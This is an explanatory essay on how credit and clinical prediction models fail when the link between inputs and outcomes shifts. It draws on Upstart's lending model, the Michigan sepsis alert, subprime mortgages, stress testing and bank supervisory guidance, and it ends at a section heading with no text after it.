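Upstart, a US company, has made adapting quickly to change part of its business. Its models assess applicants and set interest rates for loans that banks, credit unions and investors fund. In 2020, government stimulus payments helped people keep up with their debts, and default rates fell sharply. The stimulus ended in late 2021, and defaults rose. Any lender that had based its predictions on the stimulus period would have mistaken the effect of temporary help for a lasting improvement in its borrowers.

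By August 2022, some of Upstart's funders had paused or reduced their lending, and the company expected its revenue to fall 25% from the second quarter to the third. In *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model*, its chief executive, Girouard (2022), argued that the model was still working. Girouard reported that, among almost two million Upstart loans made from 2018 to 2021, actual default rates rose steadily from the company's safest grade to its riskiest. Within a grade, default rates differed little between borrowers with high and low FICO scores. Girouard attributed the change in overall defaults to the economy, which can raise or lower default rates on all loans together.

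This account resembles the hypothetical lender's case (b), in which the ranking holds but calibration fails. It is plausible because LendingClub's loans followed the same pattern between 2013 and 2016. But Girouard's table combines four years of lending, so good ranking in the earlier years could hide a decline in the last one. Ranking was also only part of what Upstart's funders were paying for. An investor whose interest rate covers a 10% default rate will lose money if 15% of borrowers default, however well the model ranked them.

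Girouard reported that someone who had invested equally in every quarter's loans could expect a gross return of 9.8% a year, against a target of about 8%. All the loans that banks had kept were on course to meet their targets. Of the quarterly groups sold to investors, Girouard counted 12 that were beating expectations and five that were falling short, a total of 17, although a four-year period has only 16 quarters. These figures are company forecasts that include payments not yet received. An investor who had bought mainly in the weak quarters would have earned less than the average.

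Independent evidence on the same loans would be more persuasive. Performance reports on securities backed by Upstart loans could show losses by the date the loans were made. To test the company's defence, a researcher would need to compare those losses with the predictions made at the time and check the ranking separately for late 2021.

Girouard also wrote that it was unrealistic to expect the model to predict major economic events. The aim was for it to react faster than other lenders' models and meet its target returns on average over a full credit cycle. Investors had already challenged the company's claims about its model in a lawsuit filed in May 2022, which alleged that the model could not adequately account for economic factors such as interest rates, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. The investors dropped that case in July, but a related one continued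 in Ohio. In September 2023, the judge let some claims about the model proceed and rejected others, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Loses Bid to Escape Investors' AI Suit* (2023). The ruling did not decide whether the claims were true.

### Upstart's macro index

Upstart publishes a monthly index that estimates how much the economy is raising or lowering defaults on its loans. An index of 1.0 means economic conditions are normal for its borrowers, and 1.25 means conditions are raising defaults by 25%. A borrower with an 8% risk of default in normal conditions would have a 12% risk at an index of 1.5.

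Upstart (2026) explains in its guide to the index that its model includes the calendar date alongside thousands of details about borrowers and loans. The company calculates predictions for different dates and treats the differences as the effect of the economy. This resembles the date effect that Breeden and Leonova estimated separately from the borrower's score. To reduce the delay, the model predicts each stage of falling behind, so it can use recent missed payments without waiting another three to five months for them to become defaults. The company recalibrates its lending model to its latest reading of the economy, which changes both interest rates and approvals.

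The method depends on the borrower details capturing every important change in who applies. If riskier people began applying and the details missed this, the index would count their extra defaults as an effect of the economy. Upstart may also revise past values, so the published history may not show what the company knew when it made a loan.

In a November release, Upstart (2026) reported that the index was 1.49 on 5 October 2026 and 1.53 on 3 November, and that it had been above 1.0 since early 2022, with a peak of 1.68 in 2024. Upstart (2026) reported 1.49 again on 3 December. By the company's own measure, conditions have been worse than normal for almost five years, so its idea of normal may no longer be right. The rise and fall of 0.04 over two months is hard to interpret because the company does not publish a margin of error with its readings.

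### The overreaction of 2025

The index rose by almost 0.2 in the third quarter of 2025 and then fell back. In response, Upstart's model approved fewer applicants and charged higher rates. Applications reached their highest level in more than three years, but the conversion rate, the share of people asking for a rate who end up with a loan, fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reports that the company arranged about $2.9 billion of loans, less than the $3.3 billion analysts had expected. Its shares opened almost 15% lower the next day.

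In Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Girouard said the model was "maybe overreacting", but argued that "having a model that overreacts is better than having ones that underreact". The chief technology officer, Paul Gu, attributed part of the reaction to sampling error. Upstart has a lot of data, but its borrowers are a small sample of the economy, so some of the apparent deterioration was chance. Gu expected new calibration methods to halve the unwanted monthly variation in conversion.

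The drop in conversion had smaller causes too. Borrowers were repaying early, which reduces the interest a loan earns, so the model charged higher rates to compensate. Upstart also began including home-loan enquiries in the calculation that quarter, which it estimated could account for up to half a percentage point of the drop (Upstart, 2025).

Nobody can know for certain whether the caution was a mistake, because nobody can observe how the people who were refused loans would have repaid. The index fell soon afterwards, which suggests that the alarm was mostly false. A shareholder sued Upstart in April 2026, alleging that the company had failed to disclose that its latest model often overreacted to bad economic signals, according to The D&O Diary's *Lending Platform Hit with AI Related Securities Suit* (2026). Investors had earlier sued the company over the opposite problem, a model that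 allegedly took too little account of the economy.

### Reacting late or reacting to noise

Any adaptive lender can make either mistake, and reducing one usually increases the other. Suppose the hypothetical lender receives 1,000 loan outcomes a month and recalibrates to the average default rate over its most recent months. The table shows how much that average typically varies by chance when the true rate is 3.6%, and how quickly it responds once outcomes start to reflect a doubling to 7.2%.

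| Months in the average | Typical error from chance | Estimate one month after the rise | Estimate six months after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 points | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 0.3 points | 4.8% | 7.2% |
| 12 | 0.2 points | 3.9% | 5.4% |

If the lender uses only the latest month, it will often raise or lower everyone's predicted risk by a sixth because of chance. If it averages over a year, it will still underestimate defaults by a quarter six months after the rise. More loans would help with both problems, but halving the error from chance takes four times as many. So to halve its unwanted variation without slowing its response, Upstart would have to get more information from the same data. Gu did not explain how its new methods do this.

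The right balance depends on what each mistake costs. With the two lending policies, tightening on a false alarm costs 2 and tightening on a true one saves 9. Even if four out of five alarms were false, the lender would still come out ahead, losing 8 on the four false ones and saving 9 on the true one. This supports Girouard's preference for a model that overreacts, provided the alarm comes early enough to avoid the loss.

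Upstart itself faces different costs. In the third quarter of 2025, fees made up $259 million of its $277 million in revenue, and those fees depend heavily on how much it lends. The company therefore loses income immediately when its model is too cautious. If the model is too lenient, much of the loss falls on the banks and investors who hold the loans, and Upstart loses income later if they stop funding new loans, as some did in 2022.

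A lender that reacts to a change at exactly the right time still cannot change the interest rates on fixed-rate loans it has already made. If it set those rates when the index was 1.2 and the index then rises to 1.5, it should expect about 25% more defaults than it allowed for. If it makes three-year loans at a steady pace, it will have replaced only about a sixth of them six months after changing its model, and the rest will still have the old rates.

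## The view that protection belongs outside the model

A lender with three-year loans on its books will lose money in a recession even if it updates its model on the first day. Its survival depends partly on how much it has lent and how much of its own money it can afford to lose, neither of which the model controls. On this view, every model will eventually be wrong about something important, so whoever uses one should be able to survive the mistake.

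The main argument is that a model's predictions give little sign that conditions have moved away from those in its training data. The hypothetical lender's decision tree, for example, predicts the same default rate at 10% unemployment as at 4.5%. A separate drift detector helps, but somebody has to choose what it measures, and the population stability index missed both cases in which the lender's predictions were wrong. Developers also cannot always correct for a change in advance. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, which used more than 109,000 cases from a German university hospital, points out that nobody could foresee how far the pandemic would change the data, so any correction had to come afterwards.

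The main protections do different jobs when a model fails:

| Protection | What it is | What it does when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Capital buffer | Money from the lender's owners, beyond the minimum it needs | Absorbs losses from any cause, but does not reduce them |
| Exposure limit | A cap on total lending, on one type of borrower or on what the model may approve alone | Reduces the loss, if the lender set it beforehand |
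| Stress test | A calculation of losses in an invented scenario | Shows in advance whether the buffer and limits are large enough |
| Fallback rule | A simple rule that replaces the model after a warning sign | Lets the lender keep operating without the model |
| Human override | Authority to overrule the model or switch it off | Can deal with a problem nobody planned for, if someone notices it |

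### A stress test for the lender

Suppose the lender has 10,000 borrowers who each owe $10,000, for a total of $100 million. It earns $4 million a year after funding and running costs but before loan losses, and it has $6 million of capital. It normally loses $6,000 on each default, but it might lose $8,000 in a deep recession. The table shows the result after one year if the lender keeps any profit.

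| Scenario | Defaults | Loan losses | Profit | Capital after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 360 | $2.16m | $1.84m | $7.84m |
| Case (b), both default rates double | 720 | $4.32m | −$0.32m | $5.68m |
| Case (c), the order reverses | 1,120 | $6.72m | −$2.72m | $3.28m |
| Case (c) with lower recoveries | 1,120 | $8.96m | −$4.96m | $1.04m |

The lender survives all four, but in the last one it has so little capital left that its own creditors might stop funding it. To have at least $3 million left, it would need to start with almost $2 million more, or set an exposure limit and reduce its lending to about $60 million.

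It can also work backwards from failure, which bankers call a reverse stress test:

default rate that uses up the capital = (yearly income + capital) ÷ (total loans × share lost on each default)

If the lender loses 80% of each defaulted loan, its capital runs out at a default rate of 12.5%, not far above the 11.2% in case (c). The lender can calculate this without a forecast or a theory of what might cause the defaults.

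None of these figures come from the lender's model. A stress test is much less useful if the lender chooses only the economic conditions and lets its model calculate the defaults. At 10% unemployment, the decision tree predicts a default rate of 3.7%, which implies a profit of about $1 million, even with low recoveries. The straight-line model predicts 6.0%, which implies a loss of $0.8 million. Both models learned from the same calm years, so neither result is good evidence that the lender is safe.

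Exposure limits can apply to particular groups too. To guard against layoffs at a few large employers, the lender could cap the total it lends to employees of any one company. It would have to set this cap without relying on its model, which rates all salaried borrowers as low risk.

A fallback rule needs a trigger, such as more than 15% of a group of 1,000 borrowers missing a payment. The lender's normal rate is about 12%, and 15% is about three standard deviations above that, so false alarms would be rare. The lender could then stop automatic approvals and lend nobody more than $3,000 until it understood the cause, although many lenders doing this at once could make a recession worse. Returning to an old scorecard might not help, because it could also rate salaried borrowers as the safest and fail for the same reason as the model. A cap on loan size avoids this problem because it does not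 depend on how borrowers are ranked.

### The sepsis alert in Michigan

Hospitals use warning systems for early detection of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital's committee on clinical AI, whose chair co-wrote the paper, switched the model off in April 2020 because it was producing spurious alerts. The pandemic had changed the hospital's patients and, with them, the link between fever and bacterial sepsis, so this was a relationship shift.

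Nurses noticed the problem first, because they were getting too many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) report in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that the hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first Covid admission. They counted the model's alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. The share of patients the model flagged each day rose from 9% (953 of 10,159) three weeks before the first Covid case to 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after it.

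Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with fewer but sicker patients, but this explains only part of the increase. Even if none of the patients who stayed away would have triggered an alert, the share of patients triggering alerts would have risen only to about 14%.

Wong and colleagues did not test whether the extra alerts were wrong, so the evidence that they were is the judgement of the hospital's staff. Some may have identified people who were seriously ill with Covid. But the researchers point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are stretched, and that hospitals had planned their responses around bacterial sepsis.

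This failure was also unusually easy to notice, because too many alerts interrupt nurses all day. If the model had started to miss cases, staff might have found out only by checking which patients later developed sepsis. The lender's failure in case (c) is also harder to notice, because the salaried borrowers it wrongly approves may keep paying for months.

Older sepsis warnings relied on simple clinical rules that commonly count fever as a sign, so they would have been a poor fallback during the pandemic. Still, the hospital may not have lost much by turning the model off. Wong and colleagues report that sepsis warning systems had not been shown to improve patients' outcomes reliably. Later research, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that one such model was no better than a coin toss when it used only data from before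 patients with sepsis received treatment or tests.

Finlayson and colleagues want hospitals to make this kind of response routine. Staff would report predictions that conflict with their own judgement, and a committee would investigate and could suspend the model. A hospital introducing a model in a new setting could first run it without showing clinicians the results. Software can also monitor for changes that staff might miss. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes a system that detected changes in hospital data, including in how often doctors ordered particular blood tests.

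### What US and British supervisors ask for

Banks must hold capital, and supervisors run stress tests on the largest ones. Supervisors' expectations for banks' models are less strict, at least in the United States. On 17 April 2026, the three main US bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It recommends that banks compare predictions with outcomes, monitor changes in customers and markets, and adjust or rebuild models that stop working. It also recommends that independent experts examine each important model and have enough authority to get it changed. If a bank urgently needs a model that it hasn't finished checking, the supervisors suggest limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

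The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance does not cover generative AI or agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. It covers other AI, so a bank should apply it to a tree-based credit model but not to a language model that reads loan applications. The sections on developing, validating, monitoring and governing models do not mention capital buffers, stress scenarios or fallback systems.

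The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit-scoring models. Its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), published the same day, announced that the supervisors planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that, for now, bankers have to work out many of the answers themselves.

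*Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that the British Parliament's Treasury Committee called in January 2026 for AI-specific stress tests to help firms prepare for market shocks caused by automated systems. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, agreed that stress tests were valuable but rejected the committee's claim that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. Breeden wrote that the Bank was developing economic scenarios for AI, adding AI to its cyber and operational tests, and working on simulations of whether AI trading agents might all react in the same way. For banks' own models, the Bank relies on principles from 2023 that apply to any technology.

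The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) includes one of these economic scenarios, in which investors lose faith in AI's profitability, US share prices fall by 45% over six quarters, and UK GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points. The Bank concluded that its stress tests in 2024 and 2025 had already covered economic damage on this scale, and that UK banks had been resilient to it.

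By November, the Bank of England was more concerned about technical failures. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that month warned that more capable AI was making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. The Bank's 2027 test of operational resilience will include a scenario involving the most advanced AI models, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The authorities also planned an exercise for December 2026 to practise responding to several AI-related incidents at once.

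The Bank may go further and base its next test of the whole financial system on AI turmoil, but it had not decided by October, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI’s Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). These plans mostly concern market crashes, automated trading and cyberattacks, rather than credit models that misjudge borrowers.

### The cost of buffers

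Capital costs more than borrowed money because shareholders expect a higher return. If they want 10% a year and the lender's other funding costs 4%, an extra $2 million of capital costs the lender about $120,000 a year, or 6–7% of its normal profit. Reducing its lending to $60 million would cost about $740,000 a year.

A buffer can also be cheaper than cautious lending. In the earlier comparison of two lending policies, the strict one earned 1.45 less per 100 lent a year on average, if 5% of years were bad. A lender that kept the lenient policy and raised its capital from 6 to 11 per 100 lent would pay about 0.30 a year for the extra capital. It could survive one bad year, but it would lose 10, and a second bad year would bankrupt it.

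The cost creates pressure to reduce buffers in good times. In December 2025, the Bank of England announced plans to lower banks' capital requirements and encourage lending, the first such reduction since the 2008 crisis, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. In November 2026, the Bank set out a cut of about half a percentage point in large banks' capital requirements for normal times. A Turkish news report, *İngiltere Merkez Bankası, yapay zeka ve Orta Doğu risklerine dikkat çekti* (2026), adds that the Bank left a separate buffer for crises at 2% and warned that larger cuts would make banks less able to absorb shocks. The Bank announced these changes on the same day it reported growing global risks, as Milliken and Seers note in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

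Capital requirements also depend partly on models. Supervisors let some large banks use their own default models to calculate how much capital their loans require. A model that underestimates risk can therefore reduce the capital available to cover its mistakes.

### Human judgement and invented scenarios

People also misjudge new conditions. Before 2007, most mortgage analysts thought a large fall in house prices was unlikely. People may also trust a model too much. Finlayson and colleagues mention that radiologists became worse at detecting disease on mammograms when they relied too heavily on a computer.

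People may be unable to check every decision an AI system makes. *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that financial firms told the Bank of England that traditional controls were under strain as the firms gave AI larger roles. Breeden has since said that it is probably unrealistic to involve a person in everything an AI agent does, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026).

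Defenders of human override can reply that a person need not check every decision. The committee in Michigan made one decision about the whole model. Its members knew that a pandemic had begun, which mattered more than anything they could have learned by reviewing individual alerts. Similarly, a manager who reads that large employers are cutting jobs can pause lending to those employers' staff before anyone defaults. Such a pause will sometimes be a mistake, as it would have been in 2020, when defaults fell.

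Stress tests have a related weakness, since the people who write the scenarios know only past crises. The results can also depend heavily on what a scenario assumes. In the Bank of England's July scenario, US and UK government bond markets kept working throughout, and the Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been worse if those markets had come under pressure. It also warned that AI was linking industries such as technology and utilities in ways that firms' own stress tests might miss.

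A scenario with large enough losses can be useful even if it gets the cause of the next crisis wrong. The 17% loss that Lehman Brothers estimated for a housing meltdown had little effect on its average forecast, but an investor running a stress test would have checked whether they could survive it. Reverse stress tests don't require anyone to imagine a cause. Somebody still has to decide how large a loss to prepare for, and a lender with only enough capital for a 12.5% default rate will fail at 13%.

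Capital also protects the lender rather than the people affected by its decisions. In case (c), some salaried borrowers still take on loans they cannot repay, while the lender turns away self-employed applicants who would have repaid. A hospital has no reserve that can make up for a missed case of sepsis, so it depends much more on limiting what the model may decide and on noticing quickly when to switch it off.

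## Did the inputs change, or the link between inputs and outcomes?

A capital buffer absorbs losses whatever their cause, but how a lender can try to keep its model accurate depends on what has changed. In a covariate shift, the old records still contain the right default rate for each type of borrower, so the lender can collect more records of the types that have become common or give more weight to the ones it has. In a relationship shift, the old records give the wrong default rates unless some of them come from a period that resembled the new one.

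A lender can reweight its records by multiplying each record's weight by its group's new share of borrowers divided by the old share. In the hypothetical lender's case (a), the self-employed share rises from 20% to 50%, so each self-employed record counts 2.5 times and each salaried record 0.625 times. The reweighted records give the correct default rate of 6.0%.

In case (c), salaried borrowers default at 12% and self-employed borrowers at 8%. In the old records those rates are 2% and 10%, so any mixture of the two groups from those records has a default rate between 2% and 10%. The true overall rate is 11.2%. The lender could get the right answer by giving extra weight to the salaried borrowers who defaulted, but only if it already knew that more salaried borrowers would default.

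### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas criticised the statistical models that governments used to compare policies. He argued that the relationships in those models resulted from people's decisions, which depend partly on the policy people expect. When policy changes, people decide differently, so relationships estimated under the old policy may no longer hold.

The standard example is inflation and unemployment. In past data, higher inflation often went with lower unemployment, so a government might hope to create jobs by allowing more inflation. But once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear.

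A lender can cause the same problem. Suppose borrowers who make one extra payment in their first year default half as often as others, because they tend to have money to spare. If the lender offers a lower interest rate to anyone who makes an extra payment, borrowers with little to spare will make one too, and the payment will be a much weaker predictor of default.

Economists have found it hard to measure how much this matters. Kiefer and Mayock (2020) note in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* that empirical tests have given the critique relatively little support, but that later studies found such tests too weak to detect these changes in small samples.

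### Subprime lending and securitisation

*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) applied the critique to American subprime mortgages. Lenders securitised many of these loans, meaning they bundled them and sold them to investors. The securitised share of new subprime loans rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006.

An investor can check hard information about a borrower, such as a FICO score or the loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan relative to the price of the house). Soft information is harder to verify. For example, a loan officer might learn in an interview that an applicant's job is insecure, or suspect that a valuer has inflated the price of a house. A lender has a reason to pay for gathering soft information if it keeps its loans, because it bears the losses. But if it sells them at a price based on the hard information, it gains little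 by rejecting an applicant whose score and ratio are good.

Suppose 100 applicants have the same FICO score. Eighty have secure finances and default at 5%, while 20 have insecure finances and default at 30%. A lender that interviews them all and rejects the insecure ones has a default rate of 5%. If it stops interviewing and accepts everyone, the rate rises to 10%. No applicant has become riskier, but a model that uses only the score will now predict half the true rate.

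Rajan and colleagues found signs of this change in the interest rates lenders charged. FICO scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in rates in 1997 and 50% in 2006, which suggests that lenders had largely stopped using other information. Rates also varied less among borrowers with the same score, especially when that score was low.

The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to about 268,000 loans made from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitised about 35% of subprime loans on average. They used it to predict how often later loans would default within two years. The predicted rates below are the actual rates minus the average errors the researchers reported.

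| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 points |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 points |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 points |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 points |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 points |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 points |

Average credit scores rose over these years, which helps explain why the model predicted fewer defaults in 2006 than in 2001. Actual defaults doubled.

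The errors were largest among borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios, for whom soft information should matter most. With models refitted every year, the error for 2006 loans was also larger for borrowers who had provided little documentation of their income and assets (20.1 points) than for those who had provided full documentation (9.8 points). The two groups lived in largely the same areas, so local economic conditions probably do not explain the difference. As a check, Rajan and colleagues predicted defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitisation had risen much, and the errors were only about 1 point.

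Falling house prices explain part of the later errors, but not the errors on loans from 2001 to 2004, when prices were still rising. For 2006 loans, refitting the model on all loans up to 2005 reduced the error from 25.5 to 15.1 points. Adding the actual change in each state's house prices over the next two years reduced it to 6.1.

Rajan and colleagues attribute the remaining error to lost soft information. Some of that error may still come from house prices, because the model had to learn their effect from homogeneous training data, drawn from years when prices had mostly risen.

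They also considered whether cheaper funding had led lenders to accept riskier borrowers. In that case, lenders should have charged a wider range of interest rates to people with the same score, but the range narrowed. The published version (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) puts more emphasis on lenders' incentive to make loans that looked good on the characteristics they reported to investors, even when other information suggested a worse borrower.

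Uday Rajan summarised the argument in the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis*: "When incentives change, the link between the data and predicted outcomes changes". According to the 2009 paper, a longer history may make predictions worse by mixing loans from different regimes. This directly challenges the view that more varied data solves the problem. Refitting on newer data did help, though, removing about 10 points of the error for 2006.

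### Mortgage models after the crisis

Securitisation cannot be the only cause of such failures. Kiefer and Mayock tested models on millions of mortgages made from 2004 to 2016, including loans to borrowers with good credit. Private securitisation collapsed around 2008, but the models still predicted badly when economic conditions changed.

For home-purchase loans, a logistic regression trained on 2006 loans underpredicted defaults on 2007 loans by 37%. Another, trained on 2007 loans, predicted more than four times as many defaults on 2015 loans as occurred. The researchers then gave the models the actual later changes in unemployment, mortgage rates and house prices, which no lender could have known at the time. This reduced the 37% error to 12%, but a model trained on 2009 loans still overpredicted defaults on 2015 loans by 42%. Random forests usually did worse than the regressions.

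Kiefer and Mayock offer an explanation based on house prices, which does not depend on lenders becoming careless. A high loan-to-value ratio makes a borrower more likely to later owe more than the house is worth, by an amount that depends on house prices. Owing more than the house is worth can lead to default, especially if the borrower also loses income. In a survey of American households, a ratio 10 points higher raised the chance of owing more than the house was worth two years later by about 1 percentage point around 2000, and by 5.3 points among households surveyed in 2009. The link between the ratio and default can therefore change even if people who owe more than their house is worth always respond in the same way.

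This kind of relationship shift can recur because house prices rise and fall repeatedly. Varied data should help. Kiefer and Mayock found that training on a mix of economic conditions generally made the regressions more stable but had little effect on the random forests.

Their results do not rule out the securitisation explanation for loans made from 2001 to 2004. Both causes may have contributed to the much larger errors on loans from 2005 and 2006.

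### Models that change what they predict

Using a model can also change the link between inputs and outcomes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to a borrower it considers likely to default. The higher payments make default more likely, so the prediction partly causes the outcome. They call such predictions performative.

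If the bank retrains its model on the new outcomes, the new predictions change interest rates again. Perdomo and colleagues studied when this process converges. A model is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

Suppose that among the hypothetical lender's self-employed borrowers

actual default rate = 8% + 0.2 × predicted default rate

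A prediction of 10% gives an actual rate of 10%, so the model is stable. If business conditions then worsen and the 8% becomes 12%, retraining has the following effect:

| Model in use | Predicted rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| Retrained once | 14.0% | 14.8% |
| Retrained twice | 14.8% | 15.0% |

The predictions approach 15% and stay there. If the multiplier were 1.2 instead of 0.2, an initial prediction of 10% would give an actual rate of 24%, and retraining would make matters worse by raising the rate to 41%, then 61%.

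Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in the data. The measure of error must also change smoothly and curve upwards enough around its lowest point that one model is clearly the best. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

A stable model is not always the best one. The lender's final prediction of 15% is accurate, but only 14% of these borrowers would default if the lender charged them as though their risk were 10%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can shape outcomes and still make predictions that no efficient test can tell apart from those outcomes. Good calibration therefore does not show that a lender's predictions are harmless.

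The theory assumes that a model would produce the same data whenever a lender used it. This is reasonable for a feedback loop in steady conditions, but a recession changes the data whatever model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues' experiment also simulated the responses to a model, so it does not show how strong such feedback is in real lending.

### Unemployment without defaults in 2020

During the pandemic, the link between unemployment and default changed in the opposite direction from the subprime crisis. *COVID-19 Broke My Credit Loss Model* (deRitis, 2020) explains that many lenders had trained their models on unemployment because defaults usually rose a few months after it did. In spring 2020, American unemployment reached double digits and the models predicted a surge in defaults, but missed payments and loan losses fell.

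The government had sent stimulus payments and increased unemployment benefits, which raised many households' incomes. Lenders also offered payment holidays, which let borrowers pause payments without being treated as behind.

If data from an earlier recession had shown that each extra point of unemployment adds 0.4 points to the default rate, the hypothetical lender's straight-line model would have predicted a default rate of 7.6% at 14% unemployment, up from 3.6% at 4%. That prediction would have been wrong, and a more precise estimate of the effect would have made the lender more confident in it without correcting it.

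deRitis describes this as a missing-variable problem. People usually stop paying because they lose income, and unemployment had been a convenient substitute for income. A model that used household income directly would have had less reason to predict a surge. But income data can be late or incomplete, and they do not record whether a lender has agreed to a payment holiday.

deRitis was writing in August 2020, while the support was still in place, and gave no default figures. The link changed again when the stimulus ended and defaults on Upstart's loans rose.

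The missing variable in the subprime study was soft information. In both cases, with a better record of borrowers' circumstances, some of the change in the link between inputs and outcomes would have appeared as a change in the inputs.

### How often the link changes

Relationship shift is common in tables of data, possibly because they often have missing variables. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces WhyShift, a collection of real shifts from US census records and traffic data. It examines 169 pairs of settings in which a model trained in one lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy in the other. A change in the link between inputs and outcomes was the main cause in 80% or 87% of the pairs (the paper gives conflicting figures).

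For example, a model that predicted which people in California had high incomes lost 10.3 points in Puerto Rico, and the researchers attributed 89% of the loss to a change in the link between inputs and outcomes. They suggest that the census data leave out economic and political conditions that differ between places. They expect the link to change less often in image recognition, because the picture usually contains what is needed to label it.

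These figures may not apply to lending over time, because most of the comparisons were between places and the researchers selected pairs with large losses. In their one comparison over time, a model of public health insurance coverage lost 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017, and only 13% of that loss came from a change in the link between inputs and outcomes.

To separate the two causes, Liu and colleagues compared models on the kinds of case common in both settings. The choice of comparison affects the result. Suppose the hypothetical lender's self-employed share rises from 20% to 50% and both groups' default rates double, so that the overall rate rises from 3.6% to 12%.

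| Mix of borrowers used for the comparison | Increase due to the link | Share of the total increase |
|---|---|---|
| Old mix, 20% self-employed | 3.6 points | 43% |
| Mix weighted towards cases common in both periods, 32% self-employed | 4.5 points | 54% |
| New mix, 50% self-employed | 6.0 points | 71% |

The change in the link between inputs and outcomes is the main cause by two of these measures but not by the third. The middle row corresponds to Liu and colleagues' method, although they applied it to drops in accuracy rather than to default rates.

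When the link between inputs and outcomes changed, a model's accuracy in the original setting often predicted its accuracy in the new one poorly. Original accuracy explained 19% of the variation in new accuracy between models for the move from California to Puerto Rico, compared with 75% for the change over time. TableShift found a strong overall correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy, but it combined many tasks, some of which were easier than others in both settings.

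The August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) expanded the collection to eight datasets and 172 pairs. Changes in the link between inputs and outcomes were still the most common kind of shift, and robust training methods did no better than ordinary ones. Performance depended more on the type of model and its settings than on the size or shape of the set of distributions that robust training guarded against.

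*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) tested models on 7,650 shifts between places, using a language model's numerical representation of each record as an input. According to the paper, the main difficulty is that the old data may contain little information about the new link between inputs and outcomes.

### Telling them apart before outcomes arrive

A lender that has only new applications can detect a change in its inputs, but it cannot tell whether the link between inputs and outcomes has changed. The population stability index, for example, stayed at zero in cases (b) and (c). *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) provides separate tests for changes in the inputs, the outcomes and the link. Testing the link requires some outcomes from the new conditions, and so does Liu and colleagues' method.

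Missed payments can give early evidence. If 30% of borrowers who miss a payment go on to default, about 7% of the lender's salaried borrowers and 33% of its self-employed borrowers normally miss one. In case (c), these figures would become 40% and 27%. Among 100 salaried borrowers, about 40 would miss a payment instead of seven, so the lender could recognise the reversal within a month or two.

Smaller changes take more data to detect. If the salaried default rate rose from 2% to 2.5%, the share missing a payment would rise from 6.7% to 8.3%. The lender would need about 900 salaried borrowers for that difference to reach two standard errors. In 2020, payment holidays would have made data on missed payments misleading, because many borrowers who had stopped paying did not count as behind.

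A lender may have good reason to suspect that the link between inputs and outcomes has changed before anyone misses a payment. Lenders set interest rates when they make loans, so the growing influence of FICO scores and loan-to-value ratios on those rates was visible before the defaults. By 2003, the two measures explained 32% of the variation in rates, about ten times as much as in 1997. An analyst who understood lenders' incentives could have concluded that the old default model was probably too optimistic, but could not have known by how much.

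Estimating the size of the change is much harder. In 2020, everyone knew about the stimulus payments, but deRitis wrote that adjustments to the models' predictions would be largely educated guesses. Rajan and colleagues advise extra caution after a change in incentives, until there are enough outcomes to fit a new model. Liu and colleagues suggest collecting outcomes first from the kinds of cases where the link seems to have changed most. For example, a lender worried about layoffs could make a limited number of small loans to salaried applicants and watch their first payments closely.

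## Can tests run in ordinary conditions reveal the failure?

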